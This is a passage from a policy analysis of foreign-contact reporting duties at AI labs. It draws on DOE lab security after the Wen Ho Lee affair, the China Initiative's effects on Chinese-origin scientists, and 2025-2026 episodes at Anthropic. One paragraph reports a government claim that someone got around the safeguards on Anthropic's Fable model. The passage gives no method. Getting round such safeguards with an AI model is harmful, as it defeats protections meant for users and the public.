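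Nobody seems to have known exactly which contacts had to be reported. The Los Alamos Study Group's *DOE's Close and Continuing Contact Rules*, a mocking commentary from a local group critical of the laboratories, advised that even lunch with a foreigner was reportable if you talked about your life, and that it was safest to avoid foreigners altogether. The Department of Energy itself came to accept that the rule was not working. Its *Reportable Contacts FAQ* said that attempts to explain the rule had "resulted in confusion" and dropped the phrase "close and continuing".

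The rewritten rule was much milder. Staff no longer had to report contacts with relatives or green-card holders unless they saw signs of a foreign intelligence service. They had to report a graduate school friend who was a Chinese citizen without a green card only once, unless something changed. If a friend's nationality had not come up naturally, the Department of Energy told staff not to try to find it out. These changes removed some of the parts that burdened naturalized citizens most, which suggests that an employer can fix a badly received rule without abandoning it. However, Directive 3, the government-wide rule since 2017, covers green-card holders again.

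Lie-detector tests were a separate measure, and their scope changed more often. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department first used them to screen staff in March 1999, when it began testing about 800 people in high-risk programs. That August it proposed testing 3,000. Congress raised the number to 13,000 in the fall, Richardson tried to return it to 800 in December, and Congress expanded the program again the next year. At one point the department expected to test more than 20,000 people. In 2006 it largely stopped screening people without a specific cause and cut the number to between 2,000 and 2,500.

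The polygraph tests raised the stakes of the reporting rule because they included questions about unauthorized foreign contacts. A scientist who had forgotten to report a friend might now have to explain the omission during a test. The tests were also not very accurate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that a test strict enough to catch most spies at the laboratories would wrongly implicate at least hundreds of innocent employees for each spy it found. It warned that screening could lower morale and deter people with scarce skills, but it did not measure these effects.

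### How Asian American scientists responded

Some employees raised their concerns with Energy Secretary Bill Richardson before any boycott began. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say* describes how Raymond Ng, an engineer at Sandia, and Joel Wong, an industrial hygienist at Livermore, organized colleagues and approached him about "ethnic profiling". Richardson set up a task force, which collected many accounts of bias at the laboratories.

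In March 2000, three months after Lee's arrest, Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education called on Asian American scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories. Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* reported that the Association for Asian American Studies joined the call in late May. Asian employees at Livermore filed a discrimination complaint, and a class action on behalf of hundreds of them followed in 2002.

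Official inquiries did little to settle the allegations of bias. The Energy Department's inspector general found no unfair treatment based on national origin, but *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001) reported that the investigation had covered only four people who had lost their security clearances. The department's ombudsman had refused to name others who had complained, citing confidentiality. A later report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, compared salaries, among other things. The boycott's leader, L. Ling-chi Wang, said it backed up everything he had been saying, while a Los Alamos spokesman told the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) that the pay comparisons ignored education and years of service.

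Many Asian American scientists believed they were under suspicion, whether or not managers were biased. Premise 2 is about what people believe, so the evidence from the laboratories supports it in a broad sense. It is harder to show that a reporting rule caused the belief.

### What happened to applications and departures

Los Alamos spokesman Jim Danneskiold said in The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (September 2000) that neither the number nor the quality of applicants had fallen overall. But he said acceptances of the most sought-after positions by Asians and Asian Americans had "virtually dried up", and more candidates of all backgrounds were turning down offers. Morgan (2000), in *Secret costs*, cited a New York Times report that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying for or accepting jobs at Los Alamos. Richard Mah, an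 associate director at the laboratory, said the boycott had seriously hurt its ability to hire Asian Americans, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*.

A laboratory has little reason to exaggerate its trouble hiring, so these admissions deserve some weight. But none gives the number of offers made and refused, so "virtually dried up" could describe a fall from ten people to one.

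The evidence on departures is thinner. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* reported a few cases in December 1999. A foreign scientist in one Los Alamos group left because he no longer felt comfortable. The researcher Feng Gai moved to the University of Pennsylvania, partly because of the Lee affair. A Chinese American scientist took early retirement and switched to unclassified work. The physicist who lost the foreign scientist also had to withdraw an offer to a postdoc he had been recruiting for almost a year, but that loss should be counted separately because it came during a moratorium on new foreign scientists from sensitive countries.

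People at Los Alamos also disagreed about why its computer scientists were leaving. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had lost half of them in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. The Christian Science Monitor attributed departures from the main computer science group to better-paid jobs in the private sector, which is plausible for the year 2000. Both explanations could be right, and nobody seems to have interviewed the people who left.

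The measures fell on different groups, which helps a little in separating their effects. Polygraph tests applied to people with access to sensitive secrets, and only Americans did classified research, most of them not of Asian descent. If the tests deterred candidates, refusals should have risen in all groups, as they did, although the technology boom could also explain that. The collapse in Asian acceptances needs a cause that affected Asians in particular, and Lee's treatment and the boycott could each explain it.

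The contact-reporting rule would also have burdened Asian scientists more, but there is little sign that it was a main grievance. The boycott began after Lee's arrest, eight months after the rule came in. In talks to end the boycott, the laboratories offered changes to hiring and promotion and also discussed unequal research opportunities. Baker and Hamilton printed more than twenty employee comments, and none mentions foreign contacts. The employees complained about FBI agents in their offices, contradictory instructions and the threat of prosecution. Scientists were far more hostile to the polygraph. A panel that the House intelligence committee sent to the laboratories in 2000 found that attitudes to it ranged from rationally to irrationally negative.

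The prosecution probably caused most of the damage, and the reporting rule by itself probably caused little. This is an inference from what people complained about, and cleared scientists may have disliked the rule but kept quiet. The rule also came with other measures. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the chair of a later commission on security at the laboratories wrote that trust between scientists and security staff had collapsed after the department imposed blanket measures in response to the scandals. Even so, foreign students grew from 16% to 19% of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000. The effect on recruitment evidently varied from place to place, though figures that stop in 2000 could miss a delayed effect.

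For an AI company, the timing of a reporting duty may matter as much as its wording. A duty that begins a few months after an arrest will remind people of the arrest. Any frontier lab that introduces such a duty now would be doing so soon after the October 2026 arrest at OpenAI.

### What research on monitoring and fairness adds

Psychologists have studied workplace monitoring far more than contact reporting. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring, such as software that tracks calls or keystrokes. Monitoring had small correlations with job satisfaction (−0.10) and stress (0.11), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of −0.10 would put about 54% of the monitored employees in the less satisfied half of the company, compared with 46% of the others. In a second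 meta-analysis, Ravid and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect on stress, and better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

Unfair treatment seems to matter more. *The Role of Justice in Organizations* (Cohen-Charash and Spector, 2001) combined studies of how fair employees thought their employer's procedures were and whether they intended to quit. The correlation was about −0.4, so employees who saw the procedures as unfair were considerably more likely to be thinking of leaving.

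Neither result applies directly to a contact-reporting duty. Keystroke software monitors people at work all day, while a reporting duty intrudes on private life a few times a year. Monitoring studies also report averages. If a third of a lab's staff strongly resented a rule and the rest barely noticed it, the average effect would look small despite a serious problem with that third. The fairness figure is uncertain because most such studies ask the same people about fairness and quitting in one questionnaire, and someone who already wants to leave may judge everything about the employer harshly. These studies also measure intentions, and many people who intend to quit never do.

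With those cautions, the difference in size suggests that having to report something would trouble most researchers only slightly, and that the danger is a rule they consider unfair. Mei might well accept filing three reports a year when Dan files two, but she is less likely to accept filing thirty-one when he files three, particularly if nobody has explained why. Explaining the rules was a weak point at the nuclear laboratories, where the same congressional panel concluded that counterintelligence training had "failed dismally" (Nextgov, *Report slams DOE counterintelligence*, 2000).

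### The case that a duty protects foreign-born staff

Supporters of a duty can reply that foreign-born researchers stand to gain the most from it. The GAO counted more than 75 attempts at espionage by foreign nationals against traveling staff from four Energy Department laboratories between 1995 and 1999. That count covers travelers of every background, so it doesn't show that immigrants were the preferred targets. But a foreign government has more leverage over a researcher whose parents live under its rule than over one with no family there.

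Suppose officials in Shanghai visit Mei's brother and ask what she works on. Without a reporting channel, she can stay silent and worry, give them some information, or tell her manager and hope he doesn't start to see her as a risk. With a good channel, she has a trained person to call and a record that she came forward. The Energy Department's rewritten rule covered such cases by asking naturalized staff to come forward if they thought a foreign service might pressure them or their relatives.

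An approach-based rule can cover that situation. The better argument for going further is that people often fail to notice an approach. In its guidance to staff, the Energy Department described how an intelligence officer first spots a useful person, then assesses and cultivates them, and only later tries to recruit them. During cultivation, the officer may simply seem like a pleasant new friend, with nothing suspicious to report. Most people are confident that they would see through this, but the department thought they were too confident. If the department was right, some reports under an approach-based rule will come too late, and a lab has to decide whether earlier warning is worth the resentment a broader rule would cause. The department compromised by requiring a report once a friendship became substantial but exempting relatives, which spares the relationships an intelligence officer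 is least likely to have invented. Relatives can still come under pressure, so the exemption only works alongside a duty to report pressure.

People in cleared jobs seem to accept these duties without much difficulty. The Department of Energy presented them to its staff as part of the "special trust" that comes with a clearance. Danneskiold told Morgan that people at Los Alamos looked for clear rules, and the scientists whom Baker and Hamilton met accepted the need for security but wanted a say before new procedures were introduced. The reporting duty has lasted many years longer than the mass polygraph program without provoking a comparable revolt. This is decent evidence that scientists can live with a duty once it is familiar, but weaker evidence about AI researchers, who could often find a well-paid job without one.

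People also use the coercion argument to keep foreign scientists out, as well as to protect them. In January 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported on a letter from senators who warned that Beijing could compel Chinese researchers to hand over what they learned at the national laboratories. The senators asked for a ban on all Chinese nationals at the sites, rather than a confidential channel for those researchers. The State Department's "assignment restrictions" raise a similar problem. AAFEN, a group campaigning to reform them, describes them as conditions on a security clearance that bar an employee from working in or on a particular country.

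A researcher who knows this may reasonably hesitate to tell a security office that someone has threatened her brother. A lab that wants such reports would need to promise beforehand that reporting a threat will not count against the employee. It would also need to keep that promise in the first few cases, since colleagues will hear what happened.

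## Chilling effects on Chinese-origin scientists under the China Initiative

From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that also extended to universities. Many Chinese-origin scientists in the United States have seen colleagues face criminal charges over gaps in disclosure forms. The program's effects on scientists are better documented than those of any other recent security measure, so it is the best available test of the third premise, that people who feel under suspicion leave or stay away.

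### How the Initiative worked and how its cases ended

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in the fall of 2018 to counter what the government saw as serious Chinese espionage against companies, universities and research institutions. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, according to South China Morning Post's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*. *Washington's scrutiny of Chinese and Chinese American scientists is hurting their productivity* (Lim, 2024) cites the same count, reporting that nearly 90% of those charged were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter of the charges led to convictions. Some cases were still open at the time of the count.

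Academics made up a small part of China Initiative cases. The government investigated about 150 of them and charged about two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a preprint about the fears of Chinese American scientists. Most of these charges concerned undisclosed ties to China, such as a grant or a university post, rather than spying. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, saw very little evidence that anyone had passed trade secrets to China (Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney who helped lead the program, later admitted that it "created a climate of fear among researchers", the Cato Institute reports. The Justice Department announced the end of the Initiative on February 23, 2022. By then several prosecutions had failed, including that of MIT professor Gang Chen, according to *When the geopolitical threat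 of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

The first academic of Chinese descent to face charges was Feng Tao, a tenured associate professor at the University of Kansas. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026) recounts his case in *华裔科学家正加速“叛离”美国，中国接得住吗？*. After Tao refused to name a visiting student as an author on a paper, the student anonymously accused him of holding a full-time job in China. The university passed the material to the FBI, which arrested Tao in 2019. He faced ten charges and a theoretical maximum of 150 years in prison, lost his job, and wore an ankle monitor for much of the case. He was eventually cleared of every charge, the last in July 2024, when an appeals court found the evidence insufficient. Hu writes from Beijing and has an obvious interest in portraying the US as unjust, but Chinese-origin researchers are likely to have heard this version of events.

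Far more scientists faced action from the agencies that funded their research than from prosecutors. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 its investigations had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases involved money or activities in China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). The Cato Institute reports that more than 100 of the scientists lost their jobs. When prosecutors charged university staff, some universities quickly fired them, while others openly supported them.

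For a lab considering a contact-reporting duty, the firings may be a better guide than the prosecutions, because a private company can fire people but can't imprison them. Most of the scientists who lost their jobs after an NIH inquiry never faced a criminal charge.

### What the scientists said

The best-known evidence on how scientists reacted comes from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, the published version of the 2022 preprint. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent answered their online survey. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from a Stanford center that studies China's economy, gives these results:

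| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid federal grants (among those who had them) | 45% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome | 35% |
| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

The 72% figure combines the 51% of respondents who felt unsafe with the 21% who were unsure, so it overstates how many felt unsafe. Respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which was unusually prominent during the pandemic, as a source of fear about as often (65%) as government investigations (67%).

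The answers about forms are the most relevant to a reporting duty. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% (about 374 people, or 29% of all respondents) said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. A smaller share, 65%, worried about coming under suspicion for their Chinese collaborations, which even a correct form would reveal.

The survey's response rate is unknown. Frightened or angry people had more reason to answer than people who had barely noticed the Initiative, so the true shares are probably lower, by an unknown amount. The survey also had no comparison group. The best source for a comparison is *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), a survey at top US universities by Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, and the University of Arizona. In it, 50.7% of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of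 US government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of other scientists. A gap that wide is hard to explain by who chose to respond.

Considering leaving is a much weaker signal than actually leaving. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, reports that the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers in the United States in March 2025, and about 75% were considering leaving. That poll covered researchers of all origins, and its respondents were worried about the Trump administration's treatment of science. Most of those 75% have presumably not left, and 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers in the 2019 sample stayed, though the two surveys asked different people in different years.

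In the preprint's survey, scientists whose universities had questioned them about their disclosures were no more likely than others to intend to leave or to avoid grants, once the analysis controlled for how afraid they were. Such an inquiry is the survey's closest equivalent to an employer asking about foreign contacts. But the result shows only that an inquiry made no additional difference among people who were equally afraid. If inquiries drive people away by frightening them, controlling for fear would hide that effect, so the result does not count against the objection to a reporting duty.

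### Whether departures sped up after 2018

Xie and colleagues also used publication records to find scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from one abroad. The number leaving rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021 and totaled 19,955 over the period. The Stanford summary reports that departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began and presents this as a sign that the Initiative pushed people out.

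Steady growth would produce nearly the same numbers. If departures had grown at a constant rate from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, or about 10% a year, the total would have been about 19,500, close to the actual figure. The average for 2019 to 2021 would have been 74% higher than the average for 2010 to 2018, even without any acceleration. The summary doesn't specify which years the 75% compares, but if it compares these two periods, a steady trend would give about the same figure.

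The preprint's figures for moves to China, which seem to leave out Hong Kong, support the same conclusion. Moves rose from 370 in 2010 to 914 in 2017, before the Initiative, and to 1,490 in 2021, growing about 14% a year in the first period and 13% in the second. If the earlier trend is extended by the same number of moves each year, it predicts 1,225 in 2021, and the other 265 could be attributed to the Initiative, whereas extending it by the same percentage predicts about 1,530, which could suggest that the Initiative had no effect. The records can't establish which trend is the right one.

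The pandemic makes the last two years even harder to interpret. China's closed borders probably delayed some moves, which could hide an acceleration. Anti-Asian violence in the United States may have prompted other moves. Papers also appear months or years after the research, so an affiliation in a 2021 paper may reflect a decision made before the pandemic.

Departures could have risen even if each scientist was no more likely to leave, because the number of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States was also growing. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) looked at 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities and found that the group had grown by about 10% a year since 2000. The paper counts only those still in their posts, so it overstates past growth. About half of them joined after 2018. Growth of 10% a year would produce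 roughly that share of recent arrivals by itself, since it doubles a group in just over seven years, but the paper treats the share as a sign that US–China tensions had damaged the profession.

China was also becoming more attractive. The share of departing scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021. Scientists who only wanted to escape American suspicion could have gone to Canada or Singapore, so the shift toward China suggests that good jobs there were part of the reason. The change was especially fast in AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment study of the 2019 sample, China now has many opportunities to work at the forefront of the field, but had few five or ten years earlier.

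Without a comparison group, a count of departures can't show whether the Initiative had an effect on them.

### Studies with comparison groups

Two studies do have comparison groups. Both use difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in one group with how it changed in a similar group over the same years. This removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general shortage of academic jobs.

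In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues compared ethnically Chinese students and researchers with others before and after 2016, when US-China relations began to deteriorate. They inferred ethnicity from names, using public CVs from ORCID, where academics list their career histories, for students and publication records for researchers. Their data end in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain the results.

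Jia and colleagues studied the NIH investigations, grouping scientists by their contacts rather than their ethnicity. They compared 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published only with people in other foreign countries.

| Study | Outcome | Group affected | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | Entering a US doctoral program | Ethnically Chinese doctoral students | Down 3.5 percentage points, or 15% |
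| Flynn and colleagues | Taking a first job in the US | Ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities | Down 3.6 percentage points, or 4% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Number of papers | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Down 8% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Stopping publishing altogether | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Up 10% |
| Jia and colleagues | Number of medical and life science papers | Scientists with past co-authors in China | Down 2% |
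| Jia and colleagues | Citations to those papers | Scientists with past co-authors in China | Down 10% |

The first two results support the third premise. Fewer ethnically Chinese students came, and fewer of those who graduated in the United States stayed. But the effect on staying was small. Across the whole sample, about 85 in 100 graduates took their first job in the United States. The rate for ethnically Chinese graduates fell by 3.6 points, so roughly four more in every 100 left than would otherwise have done so. That is far fewer than the 61% who told Xie and colleagues that they had considered leaving.

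The increase in researchers who stopped publishing does not measure emigration, because scientists who move into industry may also stop publishing. Jia and colleagues found that scientists with past co-authors in China became more likely to leave the United States after 2018, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

The students who stayed away were disproportionately strong. Among ethnically Chinese students from the top tenth of universities, entry to US doctoral programs fell by 5.7 points. Enrollment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 points, while enrollment at Chinese universities did not increase. This is fairly good evidence that the United States was pushing students away, at least until 2019, because a stronger pull from China should have kept more of them at home.

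The cause of the declines is harder to determine. Flynn and colleagues found that they began in 2016, two years before the Initiative, with no jump in student visa refusals at that time. They argue that students and scientists responded to perceived hostility in general. Output fell by about the same amount among researchers with no co-authors, grants or earlier addresses in China as among those who had them. It fell slightly less among people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom probably grew up in America.

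If people with no ties to China also felt under suspicion, exempting them from a reporting rule won't necessarily reassure them. But if general hostility caused most of the damage, one more rule may add little to it.

Flynn and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the fall in output. Ethnically Chinese professors tend to recruit Chinese graduate students, and if fewer of these students come, the professors' research groups shrink and publish less. Part of the fall would then result from lost recruits, even if the professors themselves were not afraid.

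Entry to doctoral programs also varied by state, falling by 3.5 points at universities in Republican-leaning states but not measurably changing in Democratic-leaning ones. Applications from Chinese nationals fell by about a third, relative to those from other applicants, at a university in a Republican-leaning state but did not fall at one in a Democratic-leaning state. Suitable application data were available only from these two universities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where the local political climate apparently deterred students much less.

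Jia and colleagues studied the nearest match to a contact-reporting duty, because the NIH was enforcing rules about disclosing foreign ties and the scientists at risk were those who had such ties. Their work had already declined by 2019, before the pandemic, and among those with ties to China the decline was larger for Asian scientists. Most of the 12 interviews are hard to quantify, but several scientists who had kept their jobs had given up their contacts and become less willing to start projects with people in China. They had also moved to other topics, which somewhat harmed their research.

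### Departures since the Initiative ended

Scientists of Chinese descent have kept leaving since 2022. Between 2022 and 2026, 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent gave up their American affiliations for other countries, including China, according to preliminary figures from researchers at Princeton and Harvard (The Wall Street Journal, November 2026, cited in Hu). That is about 130 to 170 a year, depending on how much of 2022 and 2026 the count includes. Since American universities employ over a thousand professors of Chinese descent in computer science alone, the annual share across all fields is probably small, but universities can't easily replace these established scientists.

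The same report cites a Stanford analysis of 1.2 million scholars, in which the number returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Most of that period came before the Initiative, which is another reason to doubt that it started the trend.

Returning scientists give mixed reasons for their move. Jun Liu, a statistician and member of the National Academy of Sciences, left a tenured post at Harvard for Tsinghua University in 2025. He wanted to be near his mother and to build a new department, and Tsinghua didn't offer him better pay. He had accepted the offer before the 2024 presidential election. Suspicion affected him mainly afterward, when he had to cancel joint projects with Harvard colleagues because listing him as a co-author might cause them trouble. He also said anti-Chinese feeling in the United States made collaboration very hard.

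Other accounts focus more on money and daily life. Sing Tao Daily's *頂尖華人科學家正在加速離開美國* (2026), covering the same Wall Street Journal report, cites funding cuts and worries about safety. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Talent Leaving Trump-Era U.S. for Home* summarizes an earlier Journal analysis that lists the immigration crackdown, housing, crime and the cost of living.

Since 2025 it has also become much harder to separate the effect of suspicion from other reasons for leaving, because scientists with no connection to China are leaving too. Fortune's *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes foreign universities recruiting American researchers with promises of stable funding and academic freedom. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists prominent moves from the first half of the year,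 including that of a Nobel Prize winner. Such lists show that leading scientists are moving, but they leave out everyone who stayed. Some turnover is also normal, and *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) finds that many scientists with American doctorates eventually go abroad.

Distrust can outlast the program that caused it. In 2024, two years after the Initiative ended, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues, who might feel "targeted and alienated" (*Pandora's Box*). Some scientists thought her statement didn't go far enough.

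### What carries over to AI labs

A lab's reporting duty would carry a much smaller threat than the Initiative did, since the worst penalty would normally be dismissal. The Initiative's effects are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how many people such a duty would drive out of the country.

The four in 100 graduates in the study by Flynn and colleagues counted as departures only because they emigrated. A researcher who dislikes one lab's rule can change employers, which is much easier. A lab with a reporting duty could therefore lose more than four in 100 of its Chinese-origin recruits, even if almost none of them left the United States. No study of the Initiative measured moves between American employers, the figure a lab would most want to know.

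The larger effect, the 15% fall in students entering US doctoral programs, is the least applicable to contact-reporting duties at AI labs. A student in Beijing choosing where to do a doctorate will pay attention to visas and news about Chinese scientists in America, but is unlikely to know what a company in San Francisco requires of its staff, so a rule at one lab would hardly affect that decision. It might have an effect if all the frontier labs adopted a nationality-based rule and Chinese media covered it.

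University scientists could also reduce their exposure without leaving, by not applying for federal grants or by dropping their Chinese co-authors, and many did or wanted to. Lab researchers usually have no grants to give up, and secrecy already limits whom they can write papers with. Most of what they could still give up is private, such as friendships with former classmates. Some would do that, but others would find it worse than losing a grant and would look for another job.

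Direct evidence on private companies is thin, but what exists suggests that workers stay. Sim and Hong (2025), cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that US–China tensions led highly skilled Chinese immigrants at American companies to put more effort into their work. Perhaps they felt they had to prove their loyalty or make themselves hard to dismiss. The extra effort helps employers in the short run, but these workers may still be resentful, and the finding is little evidence of whether they would accept an offer from a rival.

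Many researchers now at frontier labs were students or postdocs at American universities during the Initiative. They may have watched a professor be investigated, and they will have learned that a university can pass an employee's file to the FBI. A lab could quite easily reduce some of the resulting fear by promising not to penalize anyone for a late or incomplete report if they correct it when they notice. But it couldn't promise to keep the reports from the government, because a court can order it to hand them over.

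## Reactions to security measures at AI labs in 2025 and 2026

AI companies took or faced several security measures in 2025 and 2026. Their researchers' reactions are more direct evidence for the third premise than anything from universities, though none of the measures is known to have been a contact-reporting duty. One researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic partly because of its statements about China. No one is publicly known to have resigned over a government order that barred foreign staff from two Anthropic models, or over the arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI.

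### Yao Shunyu's move to Google DeepMind

Yao Shunyu, a physicist with degrees from Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models. He resigned on September 19, 2025, and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) distinguishes him from 姚顺雨, another Tsinghua graduate with the same name in English, who left OpenAI and now works at Tencent.

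Yao (2025) wrote in the blog post *My infant year as an AI researcher* that Anthropic's "anti-china statements" accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave the company. A recent company announcement had called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with that phrase, but he still saw no way to stay. The other 60% was "more complicated" and mostly involved internal information that he couldn't share. He also wanted to see how another lab worked, since Anthropic had been his only AI job and the labs no longer publish their core research.

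The percentages are hard to interpret. The statements may have been enough on their own to make him leave, but if they were less than half of the decision, he might have left anyway, perhaps a few months later. He described the work as exciting and still recommended Anthropic to other physicists, so his employer's statements about his home country evidently mattered a good deal.

Yao's post doesn't mention any reporting duty, vetting or loss of access, although the undisclosed 60% could include one of these. He objected to a public statement. A nationality-based rule would resemble that statement in one way, because a list of countries whose nationals staff must report contact with is also an official judgment about those countries. An approach-based rule needs no such list, but a lab could still provoke the same objection to a mild rule by announcing it in a blog post about the Chinese threat.

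One resignation can't show how common this reaction is, and Yao is unusually outspoken. In a 2026 interview quoted by Tech Buzz China, he said he had no mentor or old friends in the industry and so could criticize anyone. A researcher waiting for a green card, with a former adviser at the company, would have good reason to leave quietly. More people therefore probably leave for such reasons than say so publicly.

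### The order that shut out Anthropic's foreign staff

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this included "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company couldn't screen its customers by nationality, so it turned off both models for all customers. It also barred its foreign staff from using them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

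The dispute was about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way around them, but the company had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known software flaws. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a different account from White House adviser David Sacks, who said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Neither account alleges wrongdoing by foreign employees, who lost access because a license requirement on a model also covers the foreign persons who build it.

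Anthropic hasn't published how many employees lost access. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* that the government approved H-1B work visas for 219 people at the company between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of those people have probably left or obtained green cards, and it omits people on other visas. It is unclear whether green-card holders lost access. Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" would include them, but the Just Security article describes the controls as covering "foreign persons", an export-law category that excludes them.

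NDTV, citing The New York Times, reported panic inside the company and, nearly a week later, continued confusion about the reason for the order. The worry spread to other labs. According to The State of AI, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that the order could even make it illegal to develop frontier models, because many foreigners work on them at every major lab.

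The other labs had another reason to worry, because administration officials had earlier floated the idea of barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of that June's executive order on AI, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security summarizes. The episode at Anthropic was a brief version of the ban the labs had just opposed. The settlement applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department could send a similar letter about another model or to another lab.

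Most public objections had little to do with foreign staff. In its statement, Anthropic mentioned foreign staff once and otherwise argued about safeguards. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that cybersecurity executives wanted the order lifted because the order could help America's adversaries.

The lack of known resignations doesn't show that researchers would tolerate such measures for long. Eighteen days is a short time to find a new job, and most people would wait to see whether access came back. Anthropic was also heading toward a stock market listing, which gave staff a financial reason to stay. Moving to another American lab would have offered little protection, since the government could send that lab the same letter. Staff could also blame the government while their employer negotiated on their behalf, whereas under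 a reporting duty the employer itself would be asking about their friends.

The order was also much harsher than a reporting duty, because researchers can still work if they have to fill in a form but can't do much of their job without access to the model. The order belongs with the license requirements and bans, and it is relevant to a reporting duty mainly because it gave foreign staff a concrete example of how quickly they could lose access.

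### What the hiring figures can and can't show

If many foreign researchers had left Anthropic, its overall hiring figures might show it. Fortune (2026) published data from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent, on how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hired for every one who left. In 2025 the figure was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, hiring 25% of those who left in the year to August 2026. That period includes the June order and nearly all the time since Yao's resignation.

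Neither the statements about China nor the order seems to have harmed Anthropic's general appeal much. But the hiring and departure figures aren't split by nationality, so they could hide quite a large effect on one group. Suppose 35% of Anthropic's researchers are of Chinese origin, they leave at the same rate as everyone else, and the company hires 30 people for each one who leaves. If departures in the Chinese-origin group doubled, total departures would rise by 35% and the ratio of hires to departures would fall to about 22 to 1, which is Anthropic's actual ratio and far above those of OpenAI and Meta.

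The ratio also depends on how fast a company is growing, so a lab that is hiring quickly will have a high ratio even if it loses people at an ordinary rate. The data also omit researchers abroad who decided not to apply.

Anthropic could learn more from its own records. The June order came without warning and divided staff by legal status. A naturalized American born in China presumably kept access to the models, while a Chinese citizen on a work visa on the same team lost it. If the visa holders resigned at a higher rate than the naturalized citizens in the year after the order, but not before it, the order would be the likely cause. This comparison would be one of the best available tests of whether security measures drive researchers out, although it would measure the effect of exclusion rather than of a reporting duty.

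### Whether vetting could prevent a wider exclusion

Some supporters of closer checks, including Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, argue that the checks would protect foreign researchers. In their view, the government may exclude all foreign employees if it can't tell which ones pose a risk, and a lab that checks people individually gives officials an alternative.

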